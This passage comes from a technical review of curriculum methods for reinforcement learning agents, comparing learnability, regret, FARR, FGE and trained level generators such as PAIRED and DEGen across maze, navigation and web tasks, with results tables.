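The result at 0.99 is the most informative of these, because that score is designed to favour nearly mastered levels. Under the formula above, a level with p = 0.95 scores almost exactly 0.25, while a level solved half the time scores 0.19. If each level gets about 20 attempts, the top-scoring levels are those the agent failed only once. PLR and ACCEL buffers also consisted mostly of levels that the agent had nearly or fully mastered. The poor result supports the claim that training on such levels is inefficient, although SFL's score excludes levels that the agent never failed.

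The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is less informative. The two curves rank most levels similarly, and the ProCuRL derivation relies on simplified learners that are too unlike a neural network for it to locate the peak that precisely.

The remaining shapes change the score more drastically. All of them give zero to levels that the agent always or never solves.

| Score for partly solved levels | Result in JaxNav | Result in XLand-Minigrid |
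|---|---|---|
| The same for every level | Worse than p(1 − p), better than the UED baselines | Worse than p(1 − p), better than the UED baseline |
| 1 − p, which favours hard levels | About as good as p(1 − p) | Poor |
| p, which favours easy levels | Much worse than p(1 − p) | Closest to p(1 − p) |

Giving partly solved levels equal scores was enough to beat PLR and ACCEL, so a large part of SFL's advantage may come from just finding these levels. This fits the buffer measurements, in which the regret proxies failed to pick out these rare levels from the mastered ones. Rutherford and colleagues emphasise that p(1 − p) did better still, so the ranking of partly solved levels also matters.

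The score 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate on a level, approximates regret. Setting it to zero for levels that the agent has never solved removes the impossible levels, but also the solvable levels with the highest regret. In JaxNav, training with this modified score still performed as well as training with learnability, as did an oracle run that used 1 − p on levels known to be solvable.

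Rutherford and colleagues don't explain why the same score did badly in XLand-Minigrid, but the low success rates there suggest a reason. When the agent fails most attempts, many tasks have a low but nonzero success rate. A score of 1 − p prioritizes tasks that the agent solved once, perhaps by luck, and that rarely provide a reward to learn from. In JaxNav, by contrast, SFL's tuned settings have the agent play each stored level 128 times per cycle, so even a level with p = 0.1 should produce about 13 successes.

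The results for p fit this explanation. Most random JaxNav levels are already easy, so preferring easy levels adds little. In XLand-Minigrid, the agent solves few tasks often, and further practice on those tasks may still be worthwhile. Of these scores, only learnability did well in both environments, but two environments are too few to show that it will do well in general.

### Computation and tuning

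The standard training run takes about 295 million steps in both single-agent JaxNav and Minigrid. SFL's tests would add 450 million steps in JaxNav, and they add 2.25 billion in Minigrid.

Despite the extra steps, SFL takes little more time than PLR or ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues give these run times on one GPU, without logging:

| Method | Single-agent JaxNav (minutes) | Minigrid (minutes) |
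|---|---|---|
| DR | 41.6 | 28.2 |
| PLR | 41.8 | 29.3 |
| ACCEL | 42.2 | 29.5 |
| SFL | 45.8 | 28.5 |
| Robust PLR | 83.8 | 39.3 |
| Robust ACCEL | 98.0 | 33.7 |

In single-agent JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, SFL got fewer training updates than its rivals so that it used no more time than they did. In Minigrid, every method got the same number of updates because SFL's extra time was negligible. These comparisons are fair if computing time is the constraint, but they would favour SFL if each simulated step took a lot of computing time.

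The comparison with four robots is less even because Rutherford and colleagues matched the number of updates but not the computing time. On the same type of GPU, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. SFL's lead over ACCEL was large, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain with equal computing time.

Rutherford and colleagues also tuned SFL less than its rivals. For JaxNav, they used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL, with three seeds per setting. They tried every combination of candidate values for PLR and ACCEL but varied one setting at a time for SFL, which takes fewer runs but can miss good combinations. They tuned the learning algorithm's settings for DR and reused them for every method, which if anything favours DR. For four robots, they reused the settings from the single-robot searches without a new search for any method.

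Even with a larger tuning budget, PLR and ACCEL may not have had the best available settings. The learner's settings may also have mattered, as they did when Obando-Ceron and colleagues improved PLR in Kinetix. In XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues tuned the curricula with a single seed per setting, so chance could more easily have affected which settings they chose.

Tuning could also have biased the score swaps, but in opposite directions. SFL's settings came from searches that used learnability, so they may have put PVL and MaxMC at a disadvantage, although trying two buffer sizes reduced this risk. The listed settings for PLR and ACCEL use MaxMC, so tuning may have favoured MaxMC in those algorithms. Learnability still did better there, which a tuning bias towards learnability cannot explain.

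## Training on exact regret

The score swaps showed that scoring levels by learnability produces better agents than scoring them by the regret proxies, but not whether regret is a poor target or just poorly estimated. Experiments that rank levels by exact or nearly exact regret can help distinguish these explanations. Their results depend on whether the agent can still improve on the levels with the highest regret.

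### An oracle in JaxNav

Rutherford and colleagues trained agents in single-agent JaxNav with an oracle, a method that uses information a practical curriculum wouldn't have. It follows sampling for learnability (SFL), except that it scores levels by 1 − p instead of p(1 − p) and its random levels are all solvable, so the score is close to true regret.

Only the oracle matched SFL on both the agents' worst levels and the hand-designed maps. Rutherford and colleagues take this as evidence that flawed estimates of regret, rather than regret itself, explain the weak results of earlier methods.

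The same score did poorly when the sample included impossible levels. If a fifth of the 5,000 random levels were impossible, all 1,000 of those would get the maximum score of 1. By the end of training, an agent as good as SFL's would have only about a dozen solvable levels, out of 4,000, that it almost always failed. Nearly all of the 100 places in the buffer would then go to impossible levels.

The oracle shows that bad estimates were a large part of the problem in JaxNav, but it is weaker evidence that regret is as good a target as learnability. Late in training, the two scores probably choose almost the same levels. In the test on 10,000 solvable levels, SFL's agents solved 28 in under 10 per cent of attempts and 175 in 10 to 90 per cent. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 14 of the first kind and 88 of the second, so a buffer of 100 would hold most of these levels under either score.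 (These success rates are averages over ten agents, so the overlap for a single agent could be smaller.)

The scores differ more early in training, when the oracle favours solvable levels that the agent always fails. This may do little harm in JaxNav because the robot is also rewarded for progress towards the goal, so it can learn from failed attempts. Rutherford and colleagues don't report an oracle run for Minigrid, where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. They also left the oracle out of four-robot JaxNav because regret is hard to measure there. The similar score that gives zero to levels the agent never solves did badly in XLand-Minigrid.

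The oracle also changed the score and the filtering of levels at the same time. No run combined the same filter with positive value loss (PVL) or maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from the score. No run used exact regret in prioritised level replay (PLR) either.

### Regret stagnation

Even exact regret can misdirect a curriculum. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows how this happens in regret stagnation, when the agent can't improve on the levels with the highest regret.

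The main example mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, which work like the two look-alike mazes in the discussion of learnability. The goal is on the left in one version and on the right in the other, and the agent must choose a turn without seeing the goal. It receives 1 if it finds the goal and −1 if it doesn't. Always turning left gives a regret of 0 on the first version and 2 on the second. Guessing at random minimizes the worst-case regret, giving 1 on both versions. This regret is irreducible, meaning that no policy can lower it on one version without raising it on the other.

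In the ordinary mazes, the agent receives 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret is at most 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret therefore settles on the two T-mazes, where regret is higher, showing each half the time, and stops showing ordinary mazes. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes already has a minimax-regret policy, even if it fails every ordinary maze. A minimax-regret policy is guaranteed to solve every solvable level only if a single policy can solve them all, and no policy can do that here.

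Stagnation does harm only if the agent can still improve on the neglected levels and can tell them apart from the levels with irreducible regret. Ordinary mazes meet both conditions. Beukman and colleagues note that a teacher that learns more slowly, or that has a stronger incentive to vary its levels, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

#### Does learnability avoid it?

Rutherford and colleagues cite this mismatch between regret and what the agent can learn as one reason to use their score. But learnability doesn't always avoid stagnation. While the agent guesses, the T-mazes get the maximum learnability score, just like the earlier look-alike mazes. If half of SFL's 5,000 random levels were T-mazes, they could fill its buffer. The agent might escape if it happened to start always turning left, because it would then solve one version every time and the other never, and both would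 score zero.

Learnability does better when a blind guess rarely succeeds. If the agent guesses blindly among 64 options, p is 1/64 and learnability is about 0.015, well below that of any level the agent solves half the time. Beukman and colleagues didn't include a learnability curriculum in their experiments, so they did not test these predictions.

### Refining the minimax-regret game

Beukman and colleagues' proposed solution is to keep the minimax-regret policy and improve it wherever this can't affect its behaviour on the highest-regret levels. They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret policy. The definition uses histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions so far in an episode.

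1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game. This gives a policy and a set of levels that the teacher samples.
2. Remove those levels from the teacher's options. Freeze the policy on every history that could occur when it plays them.
3. Solve the minimax-regret game again on the remaining levels. The agent may change its behaviour only on the other histories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, adding to the removed levels and frozen histories each time, until the teachers have sampled every level.

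In the example, the first round produces the T-mazes and a policy that guesses in them. The second round covers the ordinary mazes, which look different, so the agent can learn to solve them without changing its guesses.

Beukman and colleagues prove that in each round, the policy's regret on the removed levels stays the same and its worst regret on the remaining levels never rises. This is because the agent behaves as before on the removed levels, and on the others it could always keep its old policy. Its worst regret on the remaining levels may still be higher than the lowest possible, because some of them may share frozen histories with the removed ones.

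A simpler rule would be to minimise worst-case regret afresh from every point in the episode, but Beukman and colleagues give a betting game in which this fails. The agent is in one of two levels and receives a signal that names the right one 99 per cent of the time. It must then bet $100 on which level it is in. If it always follows the signal, it wins $98 on average, against $100 for an agent that knows the level, so its regret is 2. If it instead plans again after the signal, it considers only the worst case. Either level is still possible, so the safest choice is to toss a coin, which raises the regret of the whole game to 100. Freezing the earlier behaviour rules out this kind of replanning.

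#### The ReMiDi experiments

The ReMiDi algorithm approximates these steps. It runs Robust PLR for a fixed number of iterations and then starts a new buffer. To decide whether a new level differs from the old ones, it repeats the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the observations match those from an earlier level for the whole episode, it rejects the new level. If they match only at the beginning, it keeps the level but trains the policy only on the part that differs.

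Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR and gave both exact regret wherever they could calculate it. In the mazes, they used a shortest-path search to find the best possible return and subtracted the agent's average return from it. Half of the random levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on these and did poorly on the held-out mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test set. Robust PLR favored T-mazes because even a perfect solution to an ordinary maze earns a return below 1, so an ordinary maze always has lower regret than a T-maze in which the agent guesses.

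In another version, half of the levels replaced the agent's observations with zeros. Robust PLR again trained almost only on the levels with irreducible regret, and ReMiDi again did better. The Robust PLR agents still solved many of the test mazes, so practice on levels with irreducible regret was of some use.

In the third experiment, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. On levels where the answer was visible, it received 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. On levels where the answer was hidden, the rewards were ten times larger. A random guess on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. ReMiDi and Robust PLR guessed equally well on the hidden levels. On the visible levels, ReMiDi was always right and Robust PLR failed, because it had almost never trained on them.

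Finally, they trained simulated robots. In some levels, the robot had to walk forward despite disturbances. In others, it received a reward of 10,000 or −10,000 for an arbitrary action that it had no way of knowing. The best possible walking return can't be computed, so they used the return of a policy trained to convergence without disturbances. The table shows the mean return for walking without disturbances after training, over ten seeds.

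| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These experiments show that regret stagnation can happen and can have severe effects, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues built the environments to have large irreducible regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They give two reasons. A single policy can often do well on every level, and imperfect regret estimates partly hide the problem, so better estimates could make it worse.

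ReMiDi also takes a lot of compute and is hard to apply widely. In the mazes it uses four buffers of 256 levels, so checking one new level against the earlier buffers can require simulating up to 768 others. The check relies on deterministic environments, in which the same actions always produce the same observations. The theory covers only finite games in which each round reaches equilibrium, but the implementation stops each round after a fixed time.

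### FARR: training a policy for each level

A curriculum without an oracle has to estimate what is achievable on each level. The direct way is to train an agent on that level alone. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, use this idea in a method called FARR. They call a level feasible if the best policy for it earns an average return of at least λ, a threshold that the user chooses. The teacher's payoff is then

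- minus the student's return, if the level is feasible
- a large penalty, if it is not.

The teacher therefore looks for the hardest levels that some policy could still solve. This differs from maximising regret because the best policy's return is used only to decide whether a level passes the threshold.

For example, the four mazes in the first section had best possible returns of 0.964, 0.928, 0.640 and 0. With λ = 0.5, FARR excludes only the sealed maze. With λ = 0.7, it also excludes the long maze, even though the agent could learn to solve it. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest return that an optimal agent would get in the conditions expected after training.

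To compare objectives fairly, the FARR paper solved the game for each one with Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). This method repeatedly trains a new policy for each player against the opponent's current mixture of policies, adds it to a collection and recomputes the equilibrium among the collected policies. The paper tested FARR in a grid world and three simulated control tasks where the feasible levels could be calculated. FARR's agents had a higher worst-case return on those levels than agents trained with random levels, minimax return or regret.

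The comparison with regret is informative because PSRO brings both objectives close to equilibrium, so poor optimisation is less likely to explain the difference. However, the comparison measures worst-case return on feasible levels, which is exactly what FARR optimises. Regret training puts an agent at a disadvantage on this measure because a low return adds little regret on a level where even the best policy earns little. Lanier and colleagues describe regret as useful for training a broadly capable agent when the user has no preference among tasks.

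FARR's main drawback is the computation it requires, since it needs a near-optimal policy for every level whose feasibility it judges. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) points out that, on a fixed budget, FARR must either judge many levels badly or a few levels well. Training on a single hard level can also fail when the agent needs practice on easier ones first. FARR would then label a solvable level as infeasible, and the curriculum would wrongly avoid it.

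### Learning which levels are feasible

So and colleagues propose feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), a method that needs less computation, for tasks in which the agent only has to avoid unsafe states, such as a collision or a fall. Because the dynamics are deterministic, one safe episode proves that a level is feasible, but an unsafe episode does not prove that it is infeasible, since a better policy might have succeeded.

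FGE stores every level on which the agent has stayed safe and trains a classifier to predict feasibility. A share α of the training examples comes from this store and is labeled "feasible". The rest come from the agent's latest episodes and are labeled by whether it stayed safe. In theory, an impossible level gets a predicted probability of 0, since it is never labeled feasible in either source. The store matters for levels on which the agent once stayed safe but now always fails. If such a level is equally common in both sources, the classifier predicts α (0.5 by default) instead of the 0 it would predict without the store.

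The agent then trains on a mixture of three kinds of level:

- ordinary random levels
- levels that the classifier considers infeasible, in case some of them are solvable
- levels from a rehearsal list of known feasible ones on which the current policy does badly.

So and colleagues interpret the rehearsal part of FGE as maximising regret with privileged knowledge of the optimal return. If the task is deterministic and has only two outcomes, the optimal return is known exactly on any level the agent has solved before. MaxMC also relies on past successes, but FGE replaces the value function's prediction with a separate classifier that predicts whether the current policy will succeed.

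The store doesn't contain solvable levels that the agent has never solved. Unlike SFL, FGE deliberately trains on them, along with impossible levels. In one of the test environments, 90 per cent of random starting positions are easy, 9.99 per cent are impossible and 0.01 per cent are hard but feasible. Once the classifier recognises the easy ones, the share of hard positions rises from one in 10,000 random draws to one in 1,000 exploratory draws, and the other 999 are wasted on impossible positions.

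So and colleagues compared FGE with eight methods, including random levels, PLR, ACCEL, PAIRED, SFL and FARR. They report that FGE covered over 50 per cent more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. In a task where a hopping robot had to avoid falling between two platforms, FGE eventually used a third of its samples on the gap, while the other methods concentrated on it much less. Removing the exploratory levels greatly reduced FGE's coverage in a driving task, and removing the rehearsal list made training unstable in the environment with the rare starting positions.

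So and colleagues count a level as feasible if any method solved it in any run, because the true feasible set in these tasks is unknown. This never counts an impossible level as feasible, but it omits solvable levels that every method failed, so all the reported safety rates may be too high. In most environments, FGE solved almost all of the levels that only one method solved, which puts its safety rate close to 100 per cent almost by definition. The results also come from only three seeds.

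FGE avoids FARR's separate training run for each level, but it is less general. It applies to deterministic tasks with a safe or unsafe outcome, and most of its test environments have one or two adjustable parameters, while the largest has nine. A classifier can learn a boundary in such a space from examples. The experiments don't address the much harder question of whether it could do so for mazes, where moving one wall can seal off the goal.

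## Generators trained to maximise a score

Prioritised level replay (PLR), ACCEL and sampling for learnability (SFL) all start from random levels. This limits the damage from a proxy that is wrong about some levels, because a level with a misleadingly high score first has to turn up by chance. If one random maze in a million has a feature that inflates its score, a pool of 25,000 random mazes, the number SFL tests per cycle in Minigrid, has about a 2.5 per cent chance of containing such a maze.

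A trained generator is a second reinforcement learning program whose reward is the score. Each update makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If it builds a maze with a misleadingly high score, it will build more like it, and these mazes can soon take up much of the student's training. Only a trained generator fully optimises the proxy, though ACCEL does so partly, since errors in the score can build up over many generations of edits.

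A generator games its score if the score of its levels rises while the student's regret on them does not. This requires no intention, because the generator is trained only on the score and never receives the true regret. A generator can also fail because it never learns to raise the score. Both failures produce weak students, so weak students alone don't show that the score is the cause.

### What the designer sets and what the generator chooses

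In Dennis and colleagues' framework, the designer decides what can vary, such as the positions of objects in a warehouse robot's bin, and the generator chooses among the possibilities.

Later systems divide the work in the same way. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED generators that lay out mazes and race tracks. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained a generator that builds websites where an agent learns to fill in forms and book flights. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduced DEGen, whose generator builds a maze while the student walks through it.

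| System | Generator's reward | What the generator chooses | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED, race tracks | Gap between two agents' returns | 12 control points | The track is a closed loop through those points |
| PAIRED, mazes | Gap between two agents' returns | Positions of the walls, goal and start | How many times the generator may place a wall |
| Websites | Half the gap between two agents, plus a budget term | Number of pages, and which elements go on which page | A list of 40 ready-made page elements |
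| DEGen, mazes | Maximised negative advantage | The content of each tile as it comes into view | At most one goal, key and door; a random start |

The designer also decides how to keep out impossible levels. In PAIRED, a level that neither agent can solve gives the generator no reward, so there is no separate filter. DEGen sets the reward to zero if the student has never solved the level.

Other settings influence the generator without forbidding anything. Mediratta and colleagues reward it for varying its choices. DEGen's training pulls the tiles towards fixed proportions of 48.5 per cent walls, 48.5 per cent empty tiles, and 1 per cent each for the goal, key and door. The generated levels therefore reflect the designer's assumptions as well as the score.

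### Building the level as the student explores

A PAIRED generator finishes the whole level before the student enters it. It may place dozens of walls and then receive a single score, which doesn't show which walls made the level useful. Many of them may have had no effect because the student never went near them.

DEGen uses the fact that the student sees only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles:

1. The level starts empty, with the student at a random position.
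2. The generator fills every tile in the student's view. For each one, it picks the tile and then what to put there.
3. The student moves or turns.
4. If this brings empty tiles into view, the generator fills them before the student acts again.
5. When the episode data is complete, both programs update.

The generator sees the same patch as the student, plus a map of which tiles in it are still empty. Its network has a memory, so its choices can depend on what it built earlier.

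This order of events makes the feedback denser. Positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) are both averages, over the T steps of the episode, of some quantity G_t. DEGen splits the average up and gives each generator action the part that belongs to the student's steps between that action and the next one:

reward for an action = (1/T) × (sum of G_t until the generator acts again).

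For example, if the generator fills a tile at step 40 of a 100-step episode and doesn't act again until step 46, it receives (G_40 + … + G_45)/100 for that tile. If it fills several tiles at once, the formula assigns the whole amount to the last one, and the others get credit through the usual discounting of later rewards. The rewards add up to the same score as before, but they arrive much closer to the choices that caused them.

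The design also makes the levels more varied, because the student picks its actions partly at random and the same generator produces different mazes depending on where the student goes. However, the designer must know which parameters affect what the student currently sees. This is simple on a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or with a real robot. The DEGen paper suggests that a learned simulator, or world model, might eventually provide this information instead.

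DEGen's experiments used the usual mazes and a version with a key and a locked door. The student picks up the key by stepping on it, then has to face the door and use a separate action to open it. Neither step earns a reward. In most random mazes of this kind, the student can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall, but the test mazes always require the key.

### PVL and MaxMC as the generator's reward

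When DEGen's generator was trained to maximise PVL or MaxMC, the students did no better than students trained on random levels, and generally did worse, in both plain mazes and key mazes. The results for these generators appear only as training curves, but students trained on random levels had mean solve rates of 0.76 in the plain mazes and 0.52 in the key mazes.

The formulas suggest why. In the simplified case used earlier, with the same prediction v at every step, the expected PVL is p(1 − v), where p is the success rate. MaxMC normally uses the best return from many past visits to a level, but DEGen starts every rollout (the stretch of experience between two updates) with an empty level, so there are no past visits. If the student gets one attempt, the expected MaxMC is p − v. Both scores rise with p, so the generator gets a higher reward for levels that the student already solves, provided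 that the value function predicts too low a return for them.

Training a generator to maximise a score appears to do more damage than using the same score only to select levels. The best available evidence comes from the plain mazes, where ACCEL with PVL reached a solve rate of 0.87, well above random levels, while the generator trained on PVL did no better than random levels. The evidence is mixed, because selecting levels with these scores can also fail, as when PLR with PVL did far worse than random levels in the key mazes.

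The experiment doesn't show that the generator gamed its reward either. That would require evidence that PVL or MaxMC rose during training while regret did not, and the published results cover only the students' success on test mazes. The generator could learn, since it did well with a different score, but its listed training settings are the same for every score and may have suited PVL and MaxMC less well.

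### Maximised negative advantage

Maximised negative advantage (MNA) is the score that worked. Its derivation starts from a lower bound on regret. If the value function V is exact and the level is deterministic, the student's expected return is V(s_0), the prediction at the start, and a single episode gives a lower bound on the best possible return, which is unknown.

After t steps, the student has collected the rewards r_0 to r_{t−1} and is in situation s_t. Another policy could repeat exactly those actions and then carry on as the student would. Its expected return would be

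r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^{t−1}r_{t−1} + γ^t V(s_t).

The optimal policy must do at least as well as the best of these alternatives, so

regret ≥ max over t of [r_0 + … + γ^{t−1}r_{t−1} + γ^t V(s_t)] − V(s_0).

Suppose a student starts with a prediction of 0.5, reaches a corridor where the prediction is 0.9, then takes a wrong turn and fails. Its regret is at least 0.4, because it could have gone to that corridor every time. The PVL score for this episode is close to zero, because the student did worse than predicted.

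#### When the value function overestimates

The bound fails if V is a learned estimate that is sometimes too high. If the true value in the corridor were 0.2 instead of 0.9, the formula would give regret that doesn't exist. Taking the maximum makes this worse because it selects the overestimate and discards the underestimates.

DEGen's designers make two changes to limit the problem. They look for the maximum only within the next n steps, which gives fewer predictions a chance to be too high but can miss real room for improvement. They also replace V(s_0), the estimate of the student's own return, with what happened over those n steps plus the prediction at the end of them. This reduces bias but varies more from one episode to the next. The result, computed from any step t, is

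G_t^(n) = (highest value in the window) − (n-step return),

where the n-step return is the rewards over the next n steps plus the discounted prediction at the end, and the highest value is the largest such return over windows of 0 to n steps. An ordinary n-step advantage is the n-step return minus V(s_t). G reverses the sign and replaces V(s_t) with the highest value, hence the name.

The score averages the values for different window lengths, with weight (1 − λ)λ^n on length n, as in generalised advantage estimation. It then averages the results over all steps of the episode, which worked better in practice than using only the first step.

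The three-step maze from the first section shows the effect. The predictions are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, with λ = 0.5 and no discounting. In one version, the student reaches the goal on its last step, and in the other it runs out of time.

| Score | Student reaches the goal | Student runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| PVL | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| MNA | 0.06 | 0.24 |

PVL is high after a success and MNA is high after a failure that followed a promising start.

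#### Never-solved levels

MNA can also stay high on an impossible maze if the value function predicts success at the start, because every attempt falls short of that prediction. DEGen therefore sets the score to zero on any level that the student has never solved, and labels such levels "approximately unsolvable".

In the simplified case, with λ close to 1, a success contributes nothing to MNA and a failure contributes v. The expected score is v(1 − p). With v = 0.6 on every level, as in the earlier tables, the scores are:

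| Level | p | Regret | PVL | MNA without the rule | MNA with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Solved once in ten attempts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

(The last column assumes that the student has solved the third level at least once.)

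MNA ranks every level correctly here except the solvable one that the student has never solved. Without the rule, impossible levels would share the top score, and training on MNA would strongly reward a generator for walling in the goal.

If the predictions are exact, v equals p and the expected MNA is p(1 − p), the same as learnability. MNA therefore has the same weakness on levels decided by chance, because the lower bound holds only for deterministic levels.

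A DEGen level exists for only one rollout, so the generator gets nothing unless the student solves it in that rollout. If a rollout has room for two attempts, a level that the student solves in 10 per cent of attempts scores zero 81 per cent of the time. In the simplified case, a level needs both a success and a failure to score above zero, as it does when SFL estimates learnability from a few attempts.

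#### MNA and true regret

No experiment in the DEGen paper compares MNA with true regret. The evidence that MNA estimates regret is its derivation and the performance of agents trained on it. These results support MNA as a useful training score, but they can't show how closely it follows regret, because an accurate estimate of learnability might also have produced good agents. The comparison would be feasible in the plain mazes, where Beukman and colleagues computed exact regret with a shortest-path search.

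### Results and training time

The main test is the mean solve rate on eight hand-designed mazes, averaged over eight training runs. All the students trained on 13-by-13-tile mazes for the same number of updates.

| Curriculum | Plain mazes | Key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| DEGen with MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Generator that finishes the level first, with MNA | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 |

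The two generators use the same score, so their results differ because of how they build levels. The generator that completes each level before the agent plays it did much worse than random levels. The DEGen paper attributes this mainly to a lack of variety in that generator's mazes. A poor result from a trained generator may therefore be weak evidence about its score.

DEGen's lead over the replay methods is much smaller. The best replay method, which also used MNA, reached 0.92 in the plain mazes and 0.90 in the key mazes. Both gaps are about one standard error, so they could easily be due to chance.

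The generator helps more as levels get larger and random mazes rarely need the key. Further students trained on key mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 tiles and were tested on the same hand-designed mazes. At the larger size, DEGen reached 0.80 against 0.43 for the best replay method, a gap too large to be noise. At 17 by 17, the two were about equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, and in one of the eight test mazes students trained with DEGen solved 23 per cent of attempts, while those trained with PLR solved 69 per cent.

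DEGen also takes about four times as long to train. A run in the plain mazes took almost 26 hours on one GPU, compared with about 7 hours for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Its designers acknowledge that replay may be the better choice for small levels. They didn't test the replay methods with four times as much training, so the size of DEGen's advantage with equal training time is unknown.

### Why PAIRED doesn't teach the student to use the key

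Students trained by PAIRED did about as well as students trained on random levels in the plain mazes, but extremely poorly in the key mazes. The DEGen paper attributes the poor results to the antagonist.

At the start of training, neither agent knows how to use the key. If the generator builds a maze that requires it, both agents fail, the gap between their returns is zero, and the generator receives no reward. It receives a positive reward for mazes without a locked door on the route, where the antagonist sometimes does better than the protagonist. The generator therefore learns to avoid mazes that need the key, and neither agent gets the practice that would make such mazes rewarding for the generator.

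Chance successes are too rare to break this cycle. If the antagonist gets through the door by chance in one attempt out of 1,000, the average gap is at most 0.001. An ordinary maze that the antagonist solves in 60 per cent of attempts and the student in 50 per cent gives a gap of 0.1, which is at least a hundred times larger. Longer training doesn't help, because the two agents train on the same levels and tend to lack the same skills.

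MNA also gives the generator no reward for a maze that the student has never solved. But once the student has opened the door by luck, its later failures on that maze can earn the generator a reward, whereas PAIRED rewards the generator only if one agent becomes better at the maze than the other. This may explain why DEGen gets past the door, although the DEGen paper doesn't test this directly.

### Generators that fail for other reasons

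Jiang and colleagues had observed that PAIRED's race tracks drifted towards simple ones, and Mediratta and colleagues looked at this more closely. The tracks became much simpler after about two million training steps. After five million, the student still could not drive plain round tracks that the antagonist handled easily, even though both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

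The score was probably not misleading in this case, although Mediratta and colleagues describe the generator as exploiting the student. The antagonist's success shows that a much better return is possible on those round tracks, so the student's regret there was high. In theory, a generator that maximises regret should also choose the easiest level that the student still fails. But the student didn't learn from those levels, and the generator had no incentive to stop producing them.

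They tried two remedies without changing the score. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices random, which stops the generator from settling too early on a narrow set of designs. Cloning adds a term to the agents' training that pulls their behaviour towards each other, so that the student can copy what the antagonist has worked out. They measured the mean return on 20 Formula One circuits over ten seeds:

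| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 |
| PAIRED with cloning in both directions | 220 |
| PAIRED with the entropy bonus | 498 |
| PAIRED with both | 641 |
| Robust PLR | 531 |

Since all four versions of PAIRED reward the generator for the same gap, most of the original failure must have come from the way the programs trained. In the mazes, the generator's choices also became too narrow and its levels grew emptier. The entropy bonus alone raised the mean solve rate on 12 test mazes from 0.21 to 0.52, compared with 0.61 for ACCEL.

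Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the trained generator with ACCEL's random edits, but kept the gap between the agents as the score. This did worse than ACCEL with PVL, both in the mazes and in a task where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. They take this as a sign that PVL is the better score for choosing levels. Together with DEGen's results, this suggests that PVL can be adequate for choosing levels and still be a bad reward for a generator.

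#### Websites

In Gur and colleagues' web task, the generator's reward contained too little information to learn from, which is the opposite problem to exploitation. The original PAIRED failed to learn at all. Early in training, its two agents had almost the same returns, so the gap between them was close to zero whatever website the generator built.

Their first fix treats whichever agent does better on a website as the antagonist. The reward becomes

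max(R_A, R_P) − (R_A + R_P)/2,

which equals half the absolute difference between the two returns. It can't be negative, and it considerably improved the results. Dennis and colleagues had found the opposite when they tried a similar idea in their mazes.

Part of this reward measures inconsistency instead of regret, as with the clipped gaps of Dennis and colleagues. If two identical agents each make one attempt, succeed with probability p, and receive a return of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the reward averages 2p(1 − p), which is twice the website's learnability.

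The new reward still isn't enough when both agents fail. Gur and colleagues describe a shopping site whose home page has many elements but only one button that leads to the account page. Almost every attempt ends with a similar negative return, so the difference is small again. They therefore add a budget term, which depends on how often the generator leaves a slot on the website empty. The term pushes the generator to leave more slots empty when the better agent's return is negative and to fill them when it is positive.

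With both changes, the agents solved more than 80 per cent of attempts at the easiest level of some test tasks and clearly outperformed agents trained on random websites. But the budget term makes websites fuller as the agents improve, regardless of the regret estimate. The method's success is therefore partly due to the designer's assumption that fuller websites are harder.

### Levels that mislead the value function

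A generator trained to maximise PVL, MaxMC or MNA could in principle raise its reward by building levels where the value function is wrong. MNA's rule for never-solved levels blocks only the most obvious case, an impossible maze that looks promising.

In a maze where the student can see the goal at once but a wall makes the shortest route 100 steps long, the value function might predict a return of 0.95 at the first step. A student that takes the shortest route earns 0.64 under the usual reward rule. Its regret is zero, but MNA can include a shortfall of up to 0.31 at the first step. The rule for never-solved levels doesn't apply, because the student solves the maze every time. DEGen's generator would be well suited to building such mazes, since it can put the goal in view first and add the walls later.

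Direct demonstrations of a generator raising its score through value-function errors are hard to find. DEGen introduced its rule because overestimated values could give unsolvable levels high scores, but the paper doesn't report a run without the rule or measure the value function's errors on generated levels. The generators in Mediratta et al. and Gur et al. can't show this effect, because their rewards are computed from the agents' returns without value predictions.

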